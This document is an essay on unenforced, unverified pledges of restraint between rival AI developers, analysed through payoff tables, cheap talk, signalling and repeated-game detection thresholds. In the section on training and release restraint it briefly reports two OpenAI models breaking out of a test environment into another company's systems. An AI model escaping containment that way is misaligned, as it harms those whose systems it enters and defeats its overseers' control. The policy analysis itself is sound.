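# Non-binding assurances of restraint between AI developers, without verification or enforcement

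## What a non-binding, unverified assurance is

The companies that build the most capable AI models are close rivals, and in 2026 several of them said, in one form or another, that they would slow down if the others did. None of them can check whether the others have. In June Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said that AI development needs to slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On 30 November OpenAI's leaders argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how far AI may outstrip people. OpenAI also said that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable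 standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

An assurance is a statement by one developer that it will restrain itself, usually on the understanding that others will too. Restraint means that the developer trains AI models, uses them internally or releases them more slowly, or with more safeguards, than it otherwise would. In 2026, the milder form of restraint is called pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. An assurance is non-binding if breaking it carries no legal or contractual penalty. It is unverified if others have no agreed procedure for checking that the developer is keeping it.

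A call for caution is not always an assurance. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development, but they promised nothing on their employers' behalf. A delay is not an assurance either, because it is an act rather than a promise. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The company attached no condition about rivals to the delay.

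Game theorists distinguish cheap talk from costly signals. Cheap talk is a message that requires no sacrifice to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked when sent. A costly signal is an action that requires enough sacrifice that a developer with no intention of restraint would be unlikely to take it. Most assurances begin as cheap talk. The six-week delay is hard to classify because it is a costly signal only if it happened, and outsiders have mainly Anthropic's word that it did.

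Anthropic made its promise to slow down conditional on other developers verifiably slowing down too, and wrote in the same article that the systems for verifying this still have to be built. For now, the promise requires nothing of Anthropic. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post from Tech Trenches, called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", which is unkind but correctly describes the form of the promise. The harder case is an assurance that doesn't require verification, where a developer holds back based on what its rivals have told it and whatever else it learns.

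### Binding, verified, observable

A pledge between AI developers can have any one of three properties without the other two: a breach carries a penalty, others have an agreed way to check compliance, or a breach would become known even without such a check. People who argue about AI pledges often confuse these properties.

Anthropic's training delay had some legal backing but no outside verification. The company had already told investors about the delay in the filing for its stock market listing, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. For that reason, even Tech Trenches accepts that something in the schedule changed. But nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and nobody outside will see when training starts. The legal risk comes from misdescribing the delay, so it does not stop Anthropic from changing its mind.

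Embedded evaluators are the opposite case, because they check compliance but can't impose a penalty. They are independent outsiders with employee-like access to a developer, who check whether it follows its safety practices and report incidents. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to hosting them and called them the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, citing as precedent the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. An evaluator may well discover that a company has broken its word, but unless a law or contract provides a penalty, the company faces only embarrassment and whatever its rivals choose to do in response.

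Rivals can notice some broken promises even when the promises are neither legally binding nor formally verified. If a developer told its rivals it would release nothing before spring and then put a model on sale in January, they would know the same day. Incidental observation means learning about a rival's conduct without an agreed procedure, from sources such as releases, leaks, hiring and company filings. Anthropic draws a similar distinction when it treats detectability as a lower standard than verifiability. Incidental observation can expose a breach, but it can seldom establish that there has been none, because a rival that has gone quiet may be keeping its promise or may be hiding a training run.

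Here is how five kinds of arrangement compare, running roughly from the loosest to the tightest.

| Arrangement | Penalty for a breach | Agreed checking | Would a breach come out anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private understanding between developers | None | None | Only through incidental observation by the parties; outsiders may not know that there was a promise |
| Public pledge | Loss of reputation | None, unless the company adds some | Sometimes; journalists and critics are watching too |
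| Conditional company policy | Loss of reputation; the company can rewrite the policy | Usually the company judges its own compliance | Sometimes; outsiders can compare the text with what the company releases |
| Contract | Damages or a court order | Only if the terms provide for it | Sometimes; a lawsuit can also bring documents into the open |
| Inspected treaty | A breach of international law, which the other side answers by retaliating or withdrawing | Inspectors with agreed rights | Often; satellites and intelligence services add to the inspections |

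Real arrangements can move between rows. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on safety practices that six US companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord began as a public pledge. In December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and said they would aim to have board committees review compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The pledge is therefore gaining some checks while remaining voluntary. Who sees the results matters as much as whether anyone checks, because an auditor who reported only to a company's own board would leave its rivals as uncertain as before.

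Most conditional company policies are if-then commitments, which require certain safeguards to be in place if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed versions by 2024, and regulators could in principle enforce such commitments. These policies depend on what the developer's own model can do, whereas an assurance between rivals depends on what the other company does, which is much harder for the company giving the assurance to observe.

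A contract between developers would supply the missing penalty. But an agreement among competitors to hold back their products risks breaching competition law, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Anthropic cites a treaty as another model, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The equipment and trust behind such regimes took decades to build, and the company doubts that AI developers have that long. Even a treaty, the strictest arrangement in the table, lacks full enforcement, since no court could have compelled either superpower to comply. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

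### Restraint in training and restraint in release

A large AI model goes through several stages before release. The first is pretraining, a long and expensive stage in which the model learns from enormous quantities of data. Further training and testing follow. The developer may then use the model internally for weeks or months, including to help build the next one, before releasing it to customers. A developer can hold back at any of these stages, and how much rivals can see varies greatly between them.

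A release is public, but a training run is hard to observe from outside because data centres look much the same whatever their chips are doing. Anthropic wrote that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, that their inputs are general-purpose, and that the incentive to defect quietly is enormous, because whoever carries on while others pause could inherit the lead. To defect here means to race while others hold back, contrary to an assurance.

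The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) calculate the size of that lead in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms have in effect agreed to advance at a moderate speed g, where full speed is 1. Each sees the other's progress only after a lag L, when the internal model becomes public. A firm that secretly goes to full speed gains 1 − g on its rival per unit of time, so it is ahead by L × (1 − g) when the rival finds out. If the agreed pace is half of full speed and the lag is six months, that lead is three months of full-speed work. The rival can then go to full speed too, but the gap does not close because both firms are moving at the same speed.

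Everyone can see a release, but a promise about releases covers less than a promise about training. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that one was a research prototype OpenAI said it had never intended to release, so a promise about releases would not have covered it. A developer that withholds a model from customers can also still use it to build the successor.

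Anthropic has tried a rule aimed at that last gap. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, although safety work is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. The objection applies to most promises about what happens inside a laboratory. They restrain a company more than promises about releases do, but outsiders are less able to see whether the company keeps them.

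### Two payoff tables

Whether an assurance can have any effect depends on what each developer stands to gain by breaking it. The usual way to show this is a table for two developers, A and B, each of which either holds back or races. The first number in each cell is what A gets, and the second is what B gets. Higher numbers are better, and they include everything the developer cares about, such as profit, position and the chance of avoiding a disaster.

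The first table is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A is sure that B will hold back, A can get 3 by holding back or 5 by racing, so it races. If A is sure that B will race, A gets nothing by holding back and 1 by racing, so it still races. A therefore does not need to know what B will do. B faces the same payoffs and reaches the same conclusion, so they end up in the bottom right-hand cell with 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

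The second table is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Restraint is each side's best choice if it is confident enough that the other will also hold back.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does best by doing whatever it expects B to do. If A is sure that B will hold back, it gets 5 by holding back and 4 by racing. If A is sure that B will race, it gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Mutual restraint is therefore stable once both expect it, but so is mutual racing. A lacks confidence in B, and an assurance from B might supply it. In the first table, A would race even if it were sure that B would hold back.

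Much of the dispute over assurances between AI developers is about which of these tables describes AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* assumes the first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), doesn't settle the question. It notes that a stag hunt is the easier problem, because anything that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, and that repeated dealings can make a prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the prisoner's dilemma view to advocates of racing and disputes it, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe and provokes opponents into racing, so it may not benefit even the racer.

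A third possibility, which gets less attention, is that the developers are better off racing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each per round, and two who both develop safely earn 1 each. Game theorists call that ordering Deadlock, and on those payoffs alone there is no dilemma to solve. But the risk of disaster builds up over the race. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better for both once the chance of disaster passes about 13 per cent.

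Fudenberg and Koh find a similar dependence on risk. When the danger is low, the two firms in their model race. At middling levels, either racing or restraint can be stable, much as in the stag hunt, but a long enough lag before rivals see each other's internal progress makes secret racing advantageous, which pushes the situation back towards the first table. Which table applies therefore depends partly on how likely a race is to end in a disaster that also hurts the winner, and partly on how much developers can see of each other's progress.

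The two developers may also have different payoffs. Suppose A fears a disaster and has the payoffs in the second table, while B doesn't fear one and has the payoffs in the first. B will race whatever A does. If A understands this, it will race too, because racing gives it 2 and restraint gives it 0. A cautious developer therefore has to judge what its rival believes about the danger, as well as whether its rival is honest.

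Both tables also treat restraint as a choice between two actions, though it is a matter of degree. The 0 for holding back alone represents a real loss. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). But a developer may lose much less by slowing modestly than by halting. In a passage the Los Angeles Times quoted, Amodei argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. If he is right, the 0 overstates what a developer risks by trusting a rival's word.

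Three questions remain about assurances that nobody enforces or checks: whether they can sustain restraint at all, what makes them fail, and how much more restraint developers would show if they could monitor one another.

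## Theory: when a single promise changes behaviour

In the simplest case, two developers tell each other what they intend, then each decides in private whether to hold back or race. The game ends there, so neither can punish the other for lying. Real developers deal with each other year after year, which changes the analysis a good deal, but the one-off case isolates the effect of the promises themselves.

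### Promises in a prisoner's dilemma

In the first payoff table, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. So even if A promises to hold back, both still race, whether or not B believes the promise.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes two tests, and A's promise fails both. A message is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to follow through. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants it to be believed only when it is true. A's promise is not self-committing, because even if B believes it, A gets 5 by racing and only 3 by keeping the promise. It is not self-signalling either, because A benefits from B's restraint, and so wants B to believe the promise, whatever A plans to do.

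This reasoning assumes that A loses nothing by breaking a promise. Suppose instead that each developer would lose 2.5 by cheating a rival that had kept its promise, perhaps because it would have a bad conscience or disgusted staff would resign. Racing against a restrained rival is now worth 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Racing against a racer is still worth 1, since the promise was conditional and nobody has broken it. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Farrell and Rabin note that people who play the prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often behave as if it were a stag hunt.

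However, the loss has to exceed 2, which is what A gains by cheating, and that gain grows with the prize. A distaste for lying that changes behaviour in a game for ten dollars may be far too weak to change it in a contest for the lead in AI. It also does not make people speak plainly. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, speakers who suffer a loss when they misrepresent the facts still inflate their claims, and listeners discount what they hear.

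### How much trust a stag hunt needs

In the second table, A wants to match whatever B does, so its choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to B holding back. If A holds back, it gets 5 with probability p and 0 otherwise, an average of 5p. If A races, it gets 4 with probability p and 2 otherwise, an average of 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 5p ≥ 2 + 2p, which simplifies to p ≥ 2/3.

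An assurance therefore changes A's behaviour only if it raises p above that threshold. Raising A's confidence from 60 to 70 per cent is enough to make A switch from racing to restraint, but a much larger increase, from 20 to 60 per cent, doesn't change what A does.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If holding back alone were worth 1 instead of 0, as it might be for a developer that slowed down only a little, A would need no more than even odds that the other developer would hold back too.

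Extra rivals, by contrast, make restraint less likely to pay. Suppose that restraint pays only if every rival holds back, and that A has 90 per cent confidence in each of them separately. With three rivals, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73, just above the 2/3 that A needs. With five it is 0.59, and A should race. Five is realistic, since each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord has five fellow signatories. A would need about 92 per cent confidence in each of five rivals, or 96 per cent in each of ten, to reach the threshold.

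Both suppositions are open to doubt. Developers read the same safety research and watch the same incidents, so they may tend to hold or race together, which would make the chance that all of them hold higher than the product of their individual chances. A rival that lags two years behind might also race without spoiling the leaders' restraint. But restraint is made harder by the fact that each of A's rivals is making the same calculation about all the others, so A has to ask whether they trust one another as well as whether they are honest.

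### Aumann's objection

In a stag hunt, mutual restraint is the best outcome for both developers. The promise "I will hold back" is self-committing, because a developer that expects its rival to believe the promise does best by keeping it. Talking might therefore seem to be enough.

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that this is not enough, because a player who intends to race also wants the other player to hold back. In the second table, a racing A gets 4 if B holds back and only 2 if B races. A would therefore promise restraint whether or not it meant to hold back. B knows this, so their agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". If B's confidence in A was below 2/3 before the promise, it is still below 2/3 afterwards. Aumann's own example, whose payoffs are reproduced in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness,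 2000), sets a higher threshold than the table used here. It requires a player to be at least 7/8 sure that the other will cooperate before cooperating.

Farrell and Rabin call the promise self-committing but not self-signalling. They accept that the objection has force, but still suspect that talk would help the two players coordinate a good deal. People who share a language, they argue, start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. If A expects B to do this, A expects B to believe the promise, and A's best move is then to keep it. As Charness remarks, both positions are internally consistent. They differ over what people expect of each other, which payoffs alone can't settle.

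Joseph Farrell, whom Charness quotes, had earlier suggested that Aumann's criticism is compelling if a player chooses a move before choosing a message, but that matters are much less clear if the message comes first. Experiments partly support both sides. Charness found that the order affected behaviour, while Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found agreements fragile where players strictly prefer that their opponent make a particular choice.

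Rival AI developers are in that position, since a company that races surely prefers its competitors to stand still. Farrell's point about timing is therefore more useful for judging their assurances. A developer commits to chips, electricity and staff long before a training run begins. A promise made while those plans are open can still shape them, but once the schedule is fixed, a promise only describes a decision already made, whether truthfully or not, and rivals have good reason to treat it as Aumann would.

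### Talk about danger

Developers also share information with each other, such as how dangerous their newest models appear to be. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much one party can learn from another when their interests partly agree. In their model, the speaker knows the facts, the listener acts on what it hears, and the speaker wants the listener to go somewhat further than the listener would choose.

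Suppose A knows how dangerous the next generation of models is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and B knows only that every level is equally likely. B wants to slow down by an amount equal to the danger, but A wants B to slow down by 0.1 more than that. If B took A's figures at face value, A would add 0.1 to each, and if B subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, A would add 0.2. Precise reports are therefore worthless to B, because A would exaggerate by more than any correction B made.

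Vague messages can remove A's incentive to exaggerate. Suppose A can say only "low" or "high", with the boundary at 0.3. B responds to "low" by slowing by 0.15, the middle of the range from 0 to 0.3, and to "high" by slowing by 0.65, the middle of the range from 0.3 to 1. If A has observed exactly 0.3, it wants B to slow by 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. If A has observed less than 0.3, it prefers the response to "low", because saying "high" would make B slow by too much. As the conflict of interest grows, the categories have to become coarser. In this example, A can tell B nothing once it wants B to slow by at least 0.25 more than B would choose if it knew what A had observed.

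A developer that mostly shares its rivals' interests can credibly warn them that a danger is serious, though not exactly how serious. Assurances of restraint are harder to make credible. *Signaling Games*, a survey of the field by Sobel (2007), explains that non-binding, unverified communication conveys nothing when every speaker wants the same response regardless of the truth. A developer that has found little danger may not want its rivals to stop altogether, so a warning can be informative. But a developer that plans to race and one that plans to hold back both want their rivals to hold back.

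### The spiral of fear

That seems to lead back to Aumann's argument. The most interesting way around it is in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), which models military rivalry between states deciding whether to build new weapons. The paper does not discuss AI, but the model's structure still applies if "building" is replaced with "racing".

If neither side races, both get 0. A side that holds back while the other races loses d, the harm of being left behind. A side that races loses c, its reluctance, which covers everything it dislikes about racing, such as the expense, the bad conscience and the fear of disaster. It also gains μ, the prize for getting ahead, if the other side holds back. Each side knows its own reluctance, called its type, but not the other's. A side whose c is below μ is a committed racer, which races whatever the other does. Any other side would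 hold back if it were sure the other would too, but would rather race than be left behind.

A developer that puts the chance of its rival racing at p will race if its own reluctance is below (1 − p)μ + pd. If d is 12, μ is 0.5, and reluctance is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, then 5 per cent of developers will race even if they are sure their rival will not. Since a rival therefore races with at least 5 per cent probability, any developer with reluctance below about 1.1 will race as a precaution, which brings the share to 11 per cent. Knowing this, developers with reluctance up to 1.7 race as well. The share goes on rising, to 25 per cent, 34, 44, 55, 69, 84, and then 100. Every developer ends up racing, although 95 per cent would have been happy with mutual restraint and none has made a mistake.

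Baliga and Sjöström give the exact condition for the spiral to run to the end. If F(c) × d is at least c at every level of reluctance, where F(c) is the share of types with reluctance below c, a race is certain, however rare the committed racers are. The spiral continues only while there are slightly more reluctant types to draw in. If 5 per cent were committed racers and everyone else had a reluctance above 6, the first precautionary step could draw in only types with reluctance up to 1.1, and the spiral would stop because there are none.

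The paper shows that no spiral can start when both sides know one side's preferences. If a company's dislike of racing were beyond doubt, restraint could therefore be a reasonable choice for a nervous rival, even if the company knew little about that rival.

### How talk can stop the spiral

Before choosing, each side can now announce that it is a dove or a hawk. A scheme in which reluctant types say "dove" and aggressive types say "hawk" fails, because aggressive types would pose as doves to avoid alarming the other side into racing. The scheme that works splits the types into three groups and gives the two extremes the same message. With the numbers above, it looks like this.

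| Type | Reluctance | Share | Announcement | Conduct if both say "dove" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 2.1 | 21% | Dove | Races |
| Fairly tough | 2.1 to 3.6 | 15% | Hawk | Does not arise |
| Normal | Above 3.6 | 64% | Dove | Holds back |

If one side says "dove" and the other says "hawk", both race. If both say "hawk", both hold back, because each has revealed that it is tough but not committed to racing.

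Each group has a reason to send the message it does. Very tough types want to race while the other side holds back, and posing as doves gives them the best chance of that. Normal types say "dove" because saying "hawk" would land them in more races. Fairly tough types care most about not holding back while the other side races. They could say "dove" and hold back, but they mind racing too little to accept the risk of meeting an impostor. Saying "hawk" gets them into a race most of the time, but they always know beforehand whether one is coming.

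The spiral stops because the fairly tough types identify themselves. When both sides have said "dove", each knows that the other is not from the middle of the range, so the chain of precautionary racing cannot continue. Each can then put the chance that the other will hold back at about 75 per cent, compared with zero without talk.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of an arms race can be brought arbitrarily close to zero if committed racers are rare enough. If they make up 5 per cent, as in the table, both sides hold back in 43 per cent of pairings, and in another 27 per cent one side keeps its promise to hold back while the other breaks the same promise. For both sides to hold back 90 per cent of the time, only about 4 in 10,000 could be committed racers, and the prize for getting ahead would have to shrink in proportion. Other distributions would give better figures, but in any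 version where talk prevents a race that would otherwise be certain, committed racers sometimes arm against someone who trusted them. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval accord, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one and which Hitler signed without intending to respect it.

The parties may also not settle on the helpful scheme, because it is always an equilibrium for everyone to ignore the messages, and then the spiral runs as before. It is also hard to imagine two AI companies announcing that they are hawks and then both relaxing. The finding that seems most likely to hold outside the model is that promises carry information when some developers decline to make them. If three companies sign a statement and two refuse, the signatories learn something about each other that they would not have learned if all five had signed.

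### What the model would require of AI developers

The most important assumption is that getting ahead brings only a small advantage. Baliga and Sjöström say that if moving first brings a large advantage, the game is probably a prisoner's dilemma and their results on talk do not apply. Many people in AI believe the lead is that valuable, particularly if models speed up the development of their successors. A developer that shares this belief has a large μ and is a committed racer, even if it sincerely regrets the situation.

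The theory also assumes that committed racers are rare. A share of 5 per cent is a frequency in a population of thousands, but among half a dozen companies it becomes a judgement about particular people. A single chief executive known to think the danger is imaginary would make the share far from small.

The model also assumes that each side's reluctance is independent of the other's. That is doubtful for developers, since one alarming incident could make all of them more reluctant at once. Baliga and Sjöström cite later work suggesting that such a shared shock would not remove the spiral if enough private variation in reluctance remained. An incident might help more by changing how reluctant everyone is than by making their reluctance correlated.

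The assumption that every developer would rather race than be left behind may be too pessimistic. A developer might believe that a second racer adds more danger than it prevents, and so hold back even against a rival it knows is racing. If enough developers believed this, and their rivals knew it, the spiral would weaken, because holding back would no longer depend entirely on trust.

Finally, the model treats each side as a single decision-maker. The paper acknowledges that real countries contain factions, including extremists who gain from tension. An AI company's investors, researchers and board may also disagree about racing, and a chief executive who sincerely promises restraint may not control the decision six months later.

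### What sacrifice would prove sincerity

A developer that can't make its words credible can try a costly signal instead, and the two payoff tables show how large a sacrifice each type of developer would make to be believed. Suppose a sincere developer has the stag hunt payoffs, an insincere one has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and the rival will hold back if convinced and race if not. Being believed is worth 3 to the sincere developer, which gets 5 from mutual restraint instead of 2 from mutual racing. It is worth 4 to the insincere one, which gets 5 from racing alone instead of 1 from mutual racing. A sacrifice that hurts both equally therefore can't tell them apart, because the insincere developer would make it whenever the sincere one would.

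The sacrifice must hurt the insincere developer more than the sincere one. Economists call the general form of this requirement the single-crossing condition. Sobel's survey shows how it determines the size of the signal, which must be just large enough that the less desirable type would rather be known for what it is than copy the signal. Suppose that the sincere developer loses 0.3 for each week of delay and the insincere one loses 0.5, because it cares more about the lead. An eight-week delay takes 4 from the insincere developer, which wipes out its gain, while the sincere developer will accept up to ten weeks. A delay of eight to ten weeks therefore proves sincerity, but a six-week delay doesn't, because the insincere developer would still gain by copying it.

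That example depends on the gap between 0.3 and 0.5, which rivals can't observe. A company that was short of chips, or whose next model was late anyway, would lose very little by announcing a delay. The delay needed to deter an insincere developer also grows with what that developer stands to gain by being believed. If the gain were 8, the delay would have to last sixteen weeks, longer than the sincere developer would accept unless its own gain had risen too. A gesture that shows sincerity while the lead is worth a few months' revenue may therefore fail to show it once the lead is worth far more.

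*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) reaches a similar condition for states. Trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The obvious risk for a developer is to hold back first, without knowing what its rival will do. If the rival follows, the insincere developer has given up 2 by not racing, while the sincere one has given up nothing. If the rival races, the sincere developer has lost 2 and the insincere one only 1. On these payoffs, going first costs the insincere developer more than the sincere one only if the rival's chance of following is above one in three. Holding back first is therefore a poor test of sincerity when distrust is deepest, which is when developers most need such a test.

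Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in the laboratory, describe some scholars' more hopeful view that benign states should always be able to find signals costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk. The arithmetic above suggests that such signals can exist, but don't have to.

Signalling is wasteful even when it succeeds. In the standard model, the sacrifice needed to prove sincerity depends on how much an impostor would sacrifice to appear sincere, not on how common impostors are, so a sincere developer would need the full eight weeks to dispel even a 1 per cent suspicion. Sobel considers this unreasonable and suggests that when impostors are very rare, it may be more plausible that nobody signals.

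A developer that could prove how slowly it was training would not need to sacrifice eight weeks to show it. Sobel explains that when speakers can document the truth and cannot lie, those with the best record disclose it, those with the next best follow so as not to be mistaken for worse, and listeners come to treat silence as an admission of a poor record. If a rival declined to offer the same proof, others would therefore infer that it was not training slowly.

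## Theory: repeated dealings when cheating may go unseen

Competing developers deal with each other for years, so a company that breaks its word may suffer later, when its rivals stop holding back. The prospect of that loss can enforce a promise without a court. Its effectiveness depends on how much the company cares about future losses and whether its rivals find out that it cheated.

The simplest such arrangement is a grim trigger, in which each developer holds back until it learns that the other has raced, and then races from then on. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) credits John Nash with the observation that patient players can sustain cooperation like this if the game never ends. It adds that they can just as easily end up defecting in every period. An assurance is therefore modestly useful because it lets both developers know which pattern to expect and what would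 count as a breach. Self-interest then has to make them keep the assurance.

### How likely discovery has to be

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first payoff table, the payoff is T = 5 from racing alone, R = 3 from mutual restraint and P = 1 from mutual racing. The discount factor δ is the weight a developer gives to the next period relative to this one, accounting for the chance that the race continues. The detection probability q is the chance in each period that the other developers learn of a defection.

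Suppose A races for one period while B holds back. A gains T − R, which is 2. With probability q, B finds out and races from the next period onwards, and A then gets P instead of R in every later period. In today's terms that loss is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). A does at least as well by keeping its promise if q times the loss is no smaller than the gain, which rearranges to:

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P))

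If δ is 0.9, the loss is worth 18, so a detection probability of about 11 per cent is enough to outweigh a gain of 2. If δ is 0.6, the loss is worth only 3, and the probability has to be about 67 per cent. If δ is below 0.5, even certain detection does not deter cheating. If a period lasts three months, a payoff a year away counts for about two-thirds of its value when δ is 0.9, and about an eighth when δ is 0.6.

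The condition also covers repeated cheating, because a developer that has raced unnoticed faces the same choice again in the next period. With an 11 per cent chance of detection each period, a developer that always cheated would race for nine periods on average before anyone noticed, and would still be no better off than if it had kept its word.

Formal verification is therefore not strictly necessary. The prospect of a leak or of a former employee talking is enough to deter cheating if the developer considering it sees a real risk of being exposed that way. Deterrence depends on that developer's own estimate of q, so a company that wrongly believes nobody would notice will cheat anyway, and the arrangement will collapse when its rivals find out.

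When q is zero, no amount of patience helps, and this isn't a peculiarity of the grim trigger. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, presents a theorem that covers every equilibrium of every repeated game, however elaborate the scheme of rewards and punishments:

gain from deviating ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs)

Detectability measures how strongly a deviation changes the odds of what the others see. The variance term measures how much payoffs vary during the game. Greater patience can make up for low detectability. But if detectability is zero, the right-hand side is zero however patient the players are, so conduct can last only if nobody would gain by abandoning it.

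Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004) studied players who can see each other's actions accurately only by giving up some of their own payoff, and who decide each period whether to look. They proved that sufficiently patient players can cooperate without any explicit communication, however much looking reduces their payoff.

### Late discovery

The condition assumes that B learns of a defection in time to respond in the next period. Suppose instead that discovery is certain but takes longer, so that A can race alone for L periods before B responds. A then gets T for L periods and P for ever after. Comparing this with R for ever shows that A will keep its promise if:

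δᴸ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs the right-hand side is one half, so the longest tolerable lag is the time it takes for a future payoff to lose half its value. That is 6.6 periods if δ is 0.9, but only 1.4 if δ is 0.6.

Discovery can be both late and uncertain. If each period of racing has probability q of being discovered, L periods after it began, the best way to cheat is to race until discovered. The condition then becomes q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δᴸ(T − P) − δ(T − R)), which gives the following minimum detection probabilities.

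| Discount factor | Response after 1 period | After 3 periods | After 6 periods | After 12 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 7% | 10% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 18% | 61% | Impossible |
| 0.8 | 25% | 89% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.6 | 67% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Delay does little harm at first but much more as it lengthens. When δ is 0.9, increasing the delay from one period to three raises the required probability by 7 percentage points, and increasing it from three to six raises it by another 43.

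Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, proved that if all information arrives within K periods, patient enough players can sustain anything they could have sustained with no lag. The players treat the periods as belonging to K + 1 separate games played in turn, so that news from one round of a game always arrives before the next round of that game. Rounds of the same game are then K + 1 periods apart, which reduces the discount factor from δ to δ raised to the power K + 1. With δ at 0.9 and a lag of five periods, it falls to 0.53, just above the 0.5 at which restraint becomes impossible.

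In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a long lag undermines restraint when the danger is moderate, but no lag does when the danger is high, because racing ahead then isn't worth the risk even if nobody is watching. If the danger is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, their formula implies that the longest tolerable lag rises from zero at the bottom of the moderate range to infinity at the top.

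Delays in observing rivals also hide good behaviour. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop for good but notice a rival's stop only after a random delay. When the delay is usually long, racing until disaster strikes becomes self-enforcing, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival to follow in time. Instant observation rules out that outcome, but merely shortening the delay can backfire if the firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality. Each may then wait for proof that the other has stopped, when otherwise both might have stopped immediately.

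### When the end is in sight

If everyone knows the race will end after the tenth period, neither developer has any later restraint to protect in the tenth, so both race. Since they will race in the tenth anyway, neither gives up any later restraint by racing in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. Nash made this point too, and Friedman and Oprea report it as why repeating the game a fixed number of times doesn't help.

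Nobody knows whether or when the AI race will end. That uncertainty helps sustain restraint, because developers cannot reason backwards from a known last period, and the chance of the race ending is just part of δ. A developer that discounts money by 5 per cent a period, and thinks the race has a 95 per cent chance of lasting another period, has a δ of about 0.9. If its estimate of that chance falls to 63 per cent, δ falls to 0.6, and the detection probability needed to deter it from cheating rises from 11 to 67 per cent. Restraint is therefore hardest to sustain when developers think the race will end soon. If they can all predict when it will end, restraint may break down well before then.

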